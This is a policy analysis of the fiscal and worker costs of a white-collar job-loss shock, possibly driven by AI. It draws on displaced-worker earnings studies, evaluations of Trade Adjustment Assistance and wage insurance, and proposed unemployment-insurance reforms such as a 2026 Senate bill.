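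A rough stress test compares the size of a fund with how much revenue a state could lose:

years covered = reserves / (income tax revenue × share of it lost)

Suppose a state gets 40 percent of its general revenue from income tax and has the median reserve of 13 percent. If its income tax revenue fell by 20 percent, its budget would be short by 8 percent a year, and its reserves would last about 19 months. In California, a 30 percent fall would cost about $44 billion a year, and $20 billion in reserves would last a little over five months.

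California's money would last somewhat longer in practice. Its constitution ties minimum funding for schools and community colleges to revenue, so that minimum falls when tax collections do. This helps balance the budget by shifting part of the loss to them, though a separate school reserve of about $10 billion could cover some of it. The state can also postpone payments and borrow from its own special funds, as it has in recent budgets, but it already owes close to $30 billion from doing so.

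In a more thorough test, the Legislative Analyst's Office simulated thousands of possible 50-year futures for the state and found that reserves cover about 30 percent of the shortfalls under current rules. The simulations draw on past revenue swings, which came mostly from markets and recessions. That record has no close precedent for a lasting loss of professional salaries, so 30 percent is probably too high an estimate for a white-collar shock.

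California's experience in 2008 suggests that a state's reserve can run out quickly. The state used up the rainy day account voters had created in 2004 soon after the recession began, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Review of California's Reserve Policy*.

Federal aid could change the outcome. During the pandemic, Congress sent states relief money and paid a larger share of their Medicaid costs, and the Federal Reserve's low interest rates lifted share prices and incomes. California received billions in aid even while running a surplus. A shock confined to a few rich cities might not bring the same federal response.

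## How a white-collar shock would differ from past manufacturing shocks

Tax revenue would recover fully from a wave of office layoffs only when the laid-off workers earned about as much as before. Most evidence on how often that happens comes from studies of factory workers.

### What displaced factory workers lost

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986. They identified workers who had at least six years with one employer by 1980 and then left while the firm was shrinking by 30 percent or more, and compared them with workers who kept the same employer throughout. About three-quarters of those who left came from manufacturing.

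A displaced worker also misses the raises she would have had, so it matters how her earnings compare with those of workers who stayed. Workers who left in late 1981 earned $2,108 a year less in 1986 than in the late 1970s, after inflation, while the pay of those who stayed rose by $3,095 over the same years.

loss = $3,095 − (−$2,108) = $5,203 a year

For workers who left between 1980 and 1986, the gap five years later was about 25 percent of their old pay. It had barely narrowed since the third year, so Jacobson and colleagues saw little sign that it would close. The true average loss may be larger, because the study left out the roughly one-quarter of displaced workers who never appeared in the state's pay records again. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were probably out of work. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have added about 15 percentage points to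 the loss.

Most of the losses came after people had found new jobs. Unemployment insurance covers only the losses from time out of work, which account for at most a quarter of what these workers stood to lose by retirement.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that men lost much more in earnings when they were laid off during high unemployment. The study used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employer. Over 20 years, with later years discounted, men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years' pay.

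If the same multiples held for the product manager earning $180,000, she would lose $252,000 (1.4 years of pay) in a good job market and $504,000 (2.8 years) in a bad one. California's unemployment insurance would pay her at most $11,700. Even an uncapped benefit of half her pay for 26 weeks, $45,000, would cover less than a fifth of the smaller loss. A white-collar shock big enough to push unemployment above 8 percent would also increase the amount each laid-off worker loses.

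Losing a job to technology seems to reduce later earnings more than losing one for other reasons. In a study of more than 20,000 Americans, Goldman Sachs economists found that workers displaced by technology had nearly 10 percentage points less real earnings growth over ten years than people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than other displaced workers. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, the main reason was that they moved into more routine jobs, because the technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

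### Towns that recovered without their workers

Imports from China eliminated about 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Economists had expected displaced workers to move to places with more jobs, or local employers to hire them. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau records to follow workers and local labor markets from 2000 to 2019 and found that neither happened on a large scale.

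After 2010, employment recovered in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, which gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. But Autor and colleagues found that nearly all of that recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first U.S. jobs. Former manufacturing workers were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move away, than similar workers in less exposed places. Many of the new jobs were in restaurants, shops, schools and health care, which pay relatively little for a given worker's skills.

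A similar recovery in lower-paid jobs would do little to restore revenue in a state that depends on income tax. California would need about fourteen new jobs at $50,000 to replace the income tax on one $200,000 salary, so San Francisco could regain as many jobs as it lost and still leave the state short of money.

Unlike factory workers, laid-off professionals might also move away, because better-educated people move more readily. A Californian who found a good job in Texas would recover, but California would permanently lose her income tax.

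### Health and mortality

Job loss can shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the pay records of Pennsylvania men to Social Security death records for 1980 to 2006. In the year after losing their jobs in a mass layoff, men with long service were 50 to 100 percent more likely to die than expected. Twenty years later, their yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher.

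Trade shocks had similar effects on whole areas. Among the studies that Dynan and colleagues review, one found larger increases in fatal overdoses in counties more exposed to Chinese imports. Another found that areas more exposed to the North American Free Trade Agreement had higher mortality for 15 years, especially among working-age men. A study of plant closures in Austria found only small effects on antidepressant use and hospital stays, but Austrians, unlike many Americans, keep their health insurance when they lose a job.

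Nobody knows how far these results apply to laid-off professionals. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that better-educated people suffered less distress after job loss because they had better prospects of finding new work. A concentrated white-collar shock would weaken that advantage. Another study they cite found that people who had held more prestigious jobs were more prone to depression after losing them, though education itself was protective.

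### When the shock follows the occupation

The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the China shock fairly well. Its *AI versus the China Shock* compares the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports with workers in jobs where AI could do at least half the tasks.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
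|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | More than half | 17% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas, relative to the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

EIG's strongest evidence is that earnings losses from Chinese competition differed by pay level. Over 16 years, low-wage manufacturing workers in heavily exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' earnings relative to similar workers in other industries. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, because they could leave the exposed firms before the mass layoffs and find good jobs elsewhere.

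High earners could escape the China shock by changing industries because the shock hit particular industries. An accountant at a shoe factory could do the same work for a hospital. If AI takes over much of accounting, the hospital will be cutting accountants too, and she will have to change occupations. A bigger move can mean a larger loss of earnings. In the Pennsylvania data, displaced manufacturing workers who found other manufacturing jobs were earning 17 to 19 percent less than expected after five years, while those who left manufacturing were earning 38 percent less. The high earners' record in the China shock is therefore weaker evidence about AI than EIG suggests.

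Studies differ on whether education protects pay. Manning and Aguirre cite a U.S. study in which college graduates lost 20 percent of their wages after displacement and high-school dropouts lost 3 percent, perhaps because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated. Goldman found that young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology. They moved into more analytical work, which AI is now learning to do.

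*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) uses patents and pay records to study how technological change in an occupation affects the people already in it. Labor-saving technology reduced earnings growth for all kinds of workers, with or without degrees. Technology that makes workers more productive hurt mainly those who were older or highly paid for their occupation. *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (Papanikolaou, 2025) explains that demand for an occupation can grow while experienced workers lose their jobs, because the new work goes to entrants with different skills. If AI followed this pattern, it would displace the people who pay the most tax.

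So far, the ADP payroll data show that employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen among workers in their early twenties and grown among those aged 35 to 49. This pattern could change if AI gets better at what experienced staff do, but the older technologies that Kogan and colleagues studied are not a reliable guide to which workers will lose their jobs first.

EIG acknowledges that its conclusion might not hold if jobs disappear quickly, since replacing someone who works on a laptop might take little more than installing software. Fortune (2026) contrasts Detroit's decades-long decline with the view of Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman that half of entry-level white-collar roles could disappear within 18 months. The ADP data show nothing close to that pace.

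EIG replies that building enough data centers takes time and that a national shock is easier to treat than a local one. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if office layoffs weakened spending everywhere, which it couldn't do just for a furniture town in North Carolina. Lower rates would support demand in general, but they wouldn't restore a paralegal's lost occupation.

### Spread-out jobs and clustered pay

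AI exposure is spread evenly on EIG's map, which counts workers, though the tax those workers pay is not spread evenly. Manhattan and a college town can have similar shares of exposed workers, but Manhattan's include lawyers and bankers whose salaries yield many times more tax.

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Tufts University's Digital Planet research group, estimates that AI puts 9.3 million jobs and up to $1.5 trillion in income at risk, especially in high-skill technology centers. An article from the American Economic Association gives a reason to expect AI to have the most effect in expensive cities, where offices pay more for clerks and other routine staff and so have more to gain from replacing them with technology.

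The same research found that earlier office technology replaced people in routine office jobs but made scientists and engineers more valuable as computers got cheaper. Past computerization therefore helped the high earners on whom tax revenue depends. AI can now do part of the scientists' and engineers' work as well, so they may not benefit from it as they did from computers.

### The exposed workers who look most like factory workers

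Some office workers exposed to AI have much less capacity to adapt to job loss than professionals such as financial analysts. Manning and Aguirre's index of this capacity averages four scores for each occupation and ranks the results from 0 to 100. Financial analysts score 99, while general office clerks score 22, medical secretaries 23 and most other secretaries 14. These three clerical occupations employ about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers who combine high AI exposure with little capacity to adapt.

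If a third of the 6.1 million workers lost their jobs, the losses would match the manufacturing jobs lost in the China shock. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women. In the Pennsylvania study, displaced women had lost 32 percent of their pay after five years, compared with 26 percent for displaced men.

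They also work in different places from the highly paid. Their share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, and below average in San Jose and San Francisco. Many work for universities and state agencies. Public employers usually reimburse the state's unemployment fund for their former workers' benefits instead of paying the regular tax, so layoffs would immediately add to their own costs.

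Unemployment insurance replaces a larger share of a secretary's wages than a product manager's, because the benefit cap reduces her payments little or not at all. But she probably has much less saved to add to them. Her layoff also reduces income tax revenue very little, so a government that watched only its revenue could miss the workers in the most trouble.

The index also has weaknesses that matter for professionals. It scores occupations, so it can't identify a financial analyst who has no savings. Savings are also the component most closely linked to AI exposure, so the reassuring average depends heavily on money that runs out. Papanikolaou suggests counting home equity as well, which is how many households save. That would make older homeowners look better prepared, but they might have to sell their homes just as their neighbors were losing jobs too.

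### Earlier white-collar layoffs

Telephone operators are an early example of office workers replaced by a machine. Dynan and colleagues cite a study of the switch to mechanical exchanges, which found that ten years later the operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Their jobs were routine, though, and nearly all of them did the same thing.

The dot-com bust hit better-paid workers. Mann and Luo (2010), in *Crash and reboot*, found that employment and pay in Silicon Valley's high-tech industries fell sharply from 2000 to 2004, then rose gradually until 2008. Inflation-adjusted average pay was $120,064 in 2000 and $103,850 in 2008, according to eWeek's *Silicon Valley's Wage Crash by the Numbers*, and employment was still below its peak.

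The 14 percent fall in average pay doesn't show how much individual workers lost, because stock options had swollen pay in 2000 and the average leaves out everyone who left the industry. Bay Area workers who kept technology jobs through the bust generally got modest raises, while many of those who moved to other industries took large pay cuts. This fits the Pennsylvania finding that workers who leave their sector lose more earnings than those who change employers within it.

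There is much less evidence on finance workers after 2008. Employment in finance, insurance and real estate fell from about 8.3 million in 2007 to 7.7 million in 2010, but these totals don't show where people went or what they earned. The most direct evidence on displaced finance workers is from Pennsylvania in the 1980s, where they were earning just 3.5 percent less than expected five years after losing their jobs. That result is based on only 183 people in an industry that was growing at the time.

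Evidence from the Great Recession as a whole is mixed. Workers displaced in Washington State were earning 16 percent less than expected five years later. EIG cites research showing that, among workers in areas the recession hit hard, those who had earned the most were the least likely to be jobless in 2015.

The technology layoffs that began in 2022 are the most recent precedent. According to GovTech, the Bay Area had 960,400 technology jobs at the end of 2022 and 880,200 at the end of 2024, fewer than in 2019. Apricitas' *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs* describes an industry that invested heavily but hired little, even after share prices had recovered.

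Unemployment in the technology sector was 3.8 percent in April 2026, below the national rate of 4.3 percent, which suggests that most laid-off technology workers found other work or stopped looking. The rate doesn't measure whether their new jobs paid as well. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the industry of their last job, so a programmer who becomes a shop manager no longer counts as a technology worker. The best available test of whether professionals' earnings recover would be a study that tracked the pay of people laid off since 2022, as Jacobson and colleagues did for an earlier group of workers in Pennsylvania.

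Even good outcomes in these episodes wouldn't show that job losses from AI would turn out as well. Banks and software firms cut jobs because money was short or they had hired too many people, and they later needed the same kinds of workers, whereas an employer that has replaced its analysts with software may not.

### Where the public cost falls

If a California factory worker earning $50,000 is out of work for a year, unemployment benefits make up nearly half of the public cost of her layoff, and lost federal and state tax makes up the rest. For the analyst, benefits are only 13 percent of the cost. Both figures ignore any tax on what the employer saves. Most of the public cost of white-collar layoffs would therefore fall on general revenue instead of unemployment funds.

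A lasting pay cut would add to that strain. The table applies the Pennsylvania losses to the analyst, on the assumption that she would otherwise have kept earning $200,000.

| If she loses as much as displaced workers from | Loss after five years | New salary | Federal income and payroll tax lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 3.5% | $193,000 | about $1,900 |
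| Professional, business and entertainment services | 14.3% | $171,400 | about $9,300 |
| All industries | 25% | $150,000 | about $17,700 |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 40% | $120,000 | about $29,500 |

At the average loss, the analyst's smaller paychecks would cost the Treasury more within four years than her year out of work. A worker on $50,000 who took the same 25 percent cut would cost it about $3,400 a year. But the analyst's figure could fall anywhere between the finance and steel rows, a fifteenfold range, because the studies of displaced professionals are too small or too old to narrow it. Regular unemployment insurance pays nothing toward a lasting pay cut, and the federal program that did, for some older workers displaced by trade, has closed to new applicants.

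## What trade adjustment assistance did for displaced workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the longest-running US program for workers who lost their jobs to a specific economic change. It offered retraining, longer unemployment benefits and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one. Congress created TAA in 1962 alongside tariff cuts and let it lapse in 2022, so workers displaced after June 30 of that year are not eligible. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials, members of Congress and AI companies have pointed to TAA as a model for AI job loss, often with little attention to what had worked.

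### How a layoff qualified

Suppose a furniture plant laid off 200 people in 2015. Within a year, three or more of the workers, their union, the company or a state career center had to file a petition with the U.S. Department of Labor. An investigator in Washington then decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, lists three grounds for approval:

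- Imports had directly reduced the plant's sales.
- The company had moved production out of the country.
- The plant was a supplier or customer of a firm that had lost sales to imports or moved production abroad.

Investigators could subpoena company records and typically decided petitions within 60 days. An approval covered everyone the plant laid off in a window of about three years around the decision, no matter who had filed. Over the program's life, investigators approved about 61 percent of petitions.

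Approved workers could train at public expense for up to three years. While training, they could draw weekly benefits for up to three years in total, at a rate tied to their state's ordinary unemployment insurance. The median cost was about $7,500 per year of training and $15,000 per year of extended benefits.

Workers aged 50 and over could take wage insurance instead. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, describe the formula:

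yearly payment = (old pay − new pay) / 2

The payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. The new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year and reached the $10,000 limit in two years.

### How few people it reached

Leibenluft reports that officials received 26 petitions in the trade adjustment assistance program's first six years and approved none, because Congress had written a strict test and the tariff commission interpreted it even more strictly. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers won approval between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Applications fell too, perhaps because many workers thought the program had ended.

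Workers in service industries became eligible only in 2009, so for 47 years the program left out most office employers. That expansion and the recession raised approvals to about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980. In 2021 the program spent $441 million on 21,286 participants. From 2009 to 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was cheap overall because few people used it, though it was fairly expensive per participant. Most of the workers it was meant for received nothing from it. During the China shock, which eliminated up to 2 million jobs, approvals covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

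### How researchers tested it

Programs like this are hard to judge because the people who sign up differ from those who don't. Someone who commits to two years of retraining may have worse job prospects than a neighbor who expects to find work next month. Three evaluations dealt with this problem in different ways.

The Labor Department commissioned the best-known evaluation of trade adjustment assistance, summarized in D'Amico and Schochet (2012). The evaluation matched participants with unemployment claimants who had similar recorded characteristics but hadn't joined the program, and followed both groups for four years.

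Hyman followed about 300,000 workers for up to ten years and estimated the effect of approval from differences in how readily investigators approved petitions. The Labor Department assigned petitions largely according to who had room in their caseload, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so two similar groups of workers could get different answers by luck. Having an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points.

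Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the minimum age of 50 for wage insurance to estimate its effect on employment. Workers just over 50 are much like those just under 50, but only the older group qualifies immediately, so a jump in employment at exactly 50 should be due to eligibility.

But the rules for federal disability benefits also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, they looked for the same jump among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. Two years after the layoffs, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age line among approved workers, and 7.7 points lower among denied ones:

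effect of wage insurance = 8.8 − (−7.7) = 16.5 points

| Evaluation | What happened to participants or eligible workers | How long it lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D’Amico and Schochet: whole program | Earned less while training, then almost caught up with similar claimants | Study stopped at four years | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant |
| Hyman: whole program | Gave up about $10,000 while training, but earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years | Yearly gain gone by the tenth year | Return of 0 to 9.1 percent a year on the money spent |
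| Hyman, Kovak and Leive: wage insurance | 8 to 17 points more likely to have a job in the first two years; $18,260 more in earnings over four | Employment gain gone by the fourth year | Saved the government more than it cost |

### Why the verdicts on retraining differ

Timing explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Most trainees spent up to two years out of work. A four-year study includes all of that lost time but only the first couple of years of higher pay, while Hyman counted about eight years of it. The participants in the 2012 evaluation had also lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses during the Great Recession, while the comparison group had often gone back to work before it.

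Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records, and the evaluators acknowledged that participants might have differed from the other claimants in other ways. Hyman's method avoids that problem but measures only the effect on workers whose petitions could have gone either way. It is weaker evidence about workers whose cases were clear-cut, though Hyman found no significant difference between industries with more and less exposure to trade.

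Hyman's evidence on whether training raised earnings is better, but it doesn't make the program a bargain. At the bottom of the estimated range, TAA only broke even, and that calculation relies on gains over a decade. Hyman considers the range a lower bound because many of the workers counted as approved never used the benefits. Critics such as Muhlhausen (2013), in the Heritage Foundation report *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, took the 2012 evaluation as proof that the program was ineffective and costly. That conclusion goes too far, but it was a fair reading of what was known at the time.

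The fading of the gains matters more for AI. Approval had no effect on formal education, and the gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman attributes the fading to short vocational courses, which taught skills that employers wanted at the time but that later went out of date.

### Why wage insurance paid for itself

Wage insurance worked by getting people back to work sooner. Workers just below the age cutoff were typically out of a job for 18 months, and eligible workers were out for about three months less. The eligible workers' new jobs paid about the same as the jobs ineligible workers found, even though the subsidy gave them a reason to accept less. This is probably because employers offer lower pay to people who have been out of work longer, so returning early offset the lower pay they were willing to take.

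The subsidy got eligible workers back to work, but they were no more likely to switch industry or county. Supporters had hoped it would also move people out of declining industries.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimate that the government saved $10,818 per eligible worker over four years through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. The subsidy and its administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, which is low partly because only about half of those eligible knew about it. Slightly more than half of the savings came from unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long under TAA. The government would save less if a worker with only 26 weeks of benefits returned to work early, but the extra tax revenue alone would probably still cover the cost.

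The result comes from firms where the researchers expected many workers to use the subsidy, although including all firms gave similar results. The program covered less than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. If half the applicants for a job had a subsidy, employers might offer less pay, and subsidized workers might take jobs that others would have filled.

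Eligibility rules also matter. Canada tested a more generous subsidy, which covered 75 percent of the pay gap for two years, and found only modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. TAA had a similar deadline until 2009, and few people used wage insurance before Congress dropped the deadline.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study in Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA's training may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance was much more cost-effective, since the average recipient collected about $5,600.

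### Leibenluft's lessons for AI

Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, blames TAA's failure mostly on its reach and the politics around it.

Congress never made a stable commitment to trade adjustment assistance (TAA). It used the program as a bargaining chip in trade deals, so funding and rules changed with each deal. In the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money every year, which kept them from hiring permanent staff. The 1974 law set up a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation. Leibenluft suggests a similar approach for AI, with funding that rises with displacement and perhaps a tax on those who profit most. He cites a study of the 2004 election that offers some evidence that half-hearted help hurts the president's party. Voters punished the party more for job losses to foreign competition, and more still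 where officials had turned down a larger share of workers who applied for aid.

The evaluations most strongly support helping workers quickly, since wage insurance worked almost entirely by shortening the time out of work. TAA often took months or years to deliver any help. Leibenluft wants a fixed deadline for approval, automatic eligibility for workers in high-risk occupations, and help that starts before the layoff where possible.

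His third lesson, giving workers more say, has less evidence behind it. His best example is a fund that the meatpacker Armour & Company ran with its unions in the 1960s. After early failures, the company and unions learned how to combine relocation and retraining. He opposes large government training vouchers because for-profit schools have a poor record when regulation is weak. He prefers "sectoral" programs, where trainers work closely with employers in a growing local industry. Those have shown large and lasting gains, but they need an industry that is hiring.

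### Proving that AI caused a layoff

TAA's hardest administrative task was deciding whether trade had caused a layoff, and deciding whether AI had caused one would be harder. An investigator could ask a furniture plant which customers had switched to imports, or whether its machines had gone to Mexico. Even with such evidence, most petitions came from industries where the answer wasn't obvious, so it mattered a great deal which investigator handled a case. Hyman, Kovak and Leive note that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of new technology at the same firm.

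Suppose an accounting firm lays off 20 of its 100 staff. It has bought AI software, some of its clients now do their own books with AI, interest rates have risen, and it hired too many people three years ago. Each of these may have contributed to the layoffs, and no record would show which jobs were lost to AI. Because most office employers will soon use AI, almost any layoff could arguably be connected to it. A loose eligibility test would admit nearly everyone, while a strict one could reject almost all applicants, as trade adjustment assistance did in the 1960s. Neither test would cover jobs lost when a firm stops hiring but lays nobody off.

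Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are already an unreliable guide to whether AI caused them. In January 2025 New York's governor told the state labor department to add an AI checkbox to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. The box may help track broad trends, but attaching consequences to the answer would make it less reliable. Companies filed 36 percent of trade petitions, which cost them nothing and helped the workers they were laying off, but they would have a strong reason to leave the AI box blank if ticking it led to a tax or bad publicity.

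Certification can also encourage layoffs. A TAA approval covered layoffs for two more years, so a company that knew its workers would receive benefits had less reason to keep them. For this reason, Hyman left out workers who lost their jobs after the decision.

### The pay ceiling

TAA's wage insurance would have done almost nothing for well-paid office workers. If the product manager who earned $180,000 took a job at $120,000, she would get nothing, because the program excludes new jobs that pay more than $50,000. If she took one at exactly $50,000, she would lose $260,000 in pay over two years and the program would replace $10,000 of it, or about 4 percent.

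The people it excluded tend to lose the most. The Hamilton Project (2023) reports that minimum-wage workers lose little in the long run, since their next job usually pays about the same. Middle- and upper-income workers with long service typically lose 15 to 25 percent of their pay for the rest of their careers.

Without the limits, though, the product manager would receive half of her $60,000 annual pay cut, or $60,000 over two years. After the income tax she would owe on it, the subsidy would cost the Treasury about $46,000. Her new job brings in about $9,000 a quarter in income and payroll tax, so the tax would cover the subsidy only if she returned to work more than a year earlier than she otherwise would. In the study, eligible workers returned three months earlier on average. Wage insurance for high earners might still be worth having, but the finding that it pays for itself comes from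 workers who had earned about $45,000 and could collect at most $10,000.

Longer benefits would carry over more easily. Three years of benefits at California's maximum would give her $70,200 instead of $11,700, but she would have to live on 13 percent of her old pay while she trained.

### Retraining for work that is changing

Between 2001 and 2007, TAA trainees most often trained to be computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. The first three jobs consist largely of tasks that software has since taken over or that AI can now do. The trainees' choices were reasonable, since employers were hiring for those jobs.

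Newer evidence is more encouraging about retraining for less exposed work than for AI-intensive work. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared people who trained through federal workforce programs with similar workers who received only job search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed jobs. An earlier summary of the same research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), reported gains 29 percent lower for those who trained for AI-intensive work than for those who chose more general training.

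The trainees had relatively low incomes, and the gains came mostly in years when employers were very short of workers. A paralegal on $55,000 who retrains as a nurse may well end up better off. For a lawyer on $200,000, no two-year course leads to comparable pay, and she gives up more income while studying because she could take a decent job instead. Retraining could still raise her earnings after the layoff, but it wouldn't restore most of the lost tax revenue.

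### Helping everyone, whatever the cause

The best practical argument for covering all displaced workers is that the cause of a job loss is hard to prove. President Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase out TAA in favor of more generous unemployment benefits for everyone, and The Century Foundation has since proposed making TAA a universal program. *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy* (Curnin, Heintze and Johnson, 2021) instead proposes adding technology as a second qualifying cause, which would still require investigating why workers lost their jobs.

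Leibenluft also argues that it would be unfair, even perverse, to give someone who lost a high-paying job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker who lost hers for another reason. He would raise the minimum level of support for everyone and add targeted help only for those who face unusual harm. Evermore also favors fixes that cover everyone, and thinks a stronger Employment Service would do more good than enrolling huge numbers of people in long courses.

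The main objection is cost. If a tenth of a year's layoffs, or about 1.9 million people at September's rate, qualified for help on TAA's scale, it would cost about $52 billion a year, more than states now spend on regular unemployment benefits. Much of that money would go to people who would have recovered anyway. Giving the same number of people wage insurance, at its average of $5,600 each, would cost about $11 billion, before any savings.

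A universal program can also target aid without determining why people lost their jobs. Wage insurance pays only people whose new job pays less than their old one, and it pays more when the loss is larger. The state already has the wage records it needs to check both amounts for most workers. But wage insurance doesn't help people who never find another job. This is a particular concern for older workers, for whom TAA designed the benefit, because the Congressional Research Service (2008) found that displaced older workers were especially likely to leave the labor force.

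## Proposals to change what displaced workers receive

Most current proposals would improve benefits for everyone who loses a job, so no official would have to prove that AI caused the layoff. A few would create separate help for workers whom AI displaces. One test of either kind is how much it would pay a California product manager who earned $180,000 a year. Under current law, she gets $450 a week for 26 weeks, or 13 percent of her former weekly pay, and the state's employers fund the benefit.

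### The October 2026 Senate bill

The most complete proposal is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a draft bill that Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon released in October 2026. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles unemployment insurance. The U.S. Senate text would require every state to pay for at least 26 weeks and to follow a more generous formula:

weekly benefit = the smaller of the state's cap and 0.75 × (best quarter's pay / 13)

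state's cap = at least 2/3 × the state's average weekly wage

For professionals, the benefit cap matters more than the 75 percent replacement rate. In a state with the lowest cap the bill allows, anyone who earned more than about 89 percent of the average wage would hit the cap. A worker on the average wage would receive 67 percent of her pay, and higher earners would receive a smaller share.

The table applies the formula to the product manager, assuming average weekly wages of $1,150 in Alabama and $1,800 in the other three states, which are close to recent figures.

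| State | Weekly benefit now | Under the bill | Share of her pay under the bill | Most she could collect now | Under the bill, in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | $275 | $767 | 22% | $3,850 | about $19,900 |
| California | $450 | $1,200 | 35% | $11,700 | $31,200 |
| New York | $869 | $1,200 | 35% | $22,594 | $31,200 |
| Washington | $1,152 | $1,200 | 35% | $29,952 | $31,200 |

The bill would greatly increase benefits in Alabama but barely change them in Washington. A California clerk who earned $50,000 a year would receive $721 a week, three-quarters of her old pay, instead of $450.

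States would have until January 1, 2028, to comply, so someone laid off in 2027 might still get the old benefit.

### Extra weeks and wider coverage

Wyden's bill builds on one he introduced in July 2025 with the same floors for weekly benefits. Sen. Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) explains how that version would rebuild Extended Benefits. Claimants would get 13 more weeks when any of these conditions held:

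- The state or national unemployment rate averaged at least 5.5 percent over three months.
- The national three-month average was at least half a point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.
- At least 5 percent of the state's labor force was drawing benefits.

The extra weeks would rise to 26 at 6.5 percent unemployment, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. The federal government would pay the whole cost instead of half.

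These triggers would fix one of the flaws in current law. The extra weeks would continue if unemployment rose and stayed high, because the 5.5 percent test doesn't compare the rate with earlier years. California's rate was 5.0 percent in October, so about 100,000 more unemployed people would bring it to the threshold. A state with low unemployment could still fail every test if the layoffs were in one city.

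The 2026 bill also changes the unemployment triggers for longer benefits and adds weeks of payments. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment, compared with 26 now. In the 2025 version, the 52 weeks came on top of the regular 26, for a total of 78. At $1,200 a week, the product manager would collect $62,400 over 52 weeks and $93,600 over 78.

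Both bills include a Jobseeker Allowance for people regular benefits don't cover, such as new graduates and the self-employed. The 2025 version pays $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, entirely from federal money. Applicants need an adjusted gross income below the Social Security ceiling, now $184,500. This part of the bill best fits the evidence so far, since young people who can't find a first office job can't claim benefits under current law.

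When unemployment is above 7.5 percent, people with a record of self-employment could claim a supplement to the allowance that brings their total to about 75 percent of their previous earnings. Bennet's summary lists no weekly cap on the supplement. Without one, a freelancer who had made $180,000 a year could collect nearly $2,600 a week, more than twice what the product manager would get after losing a salaried job.

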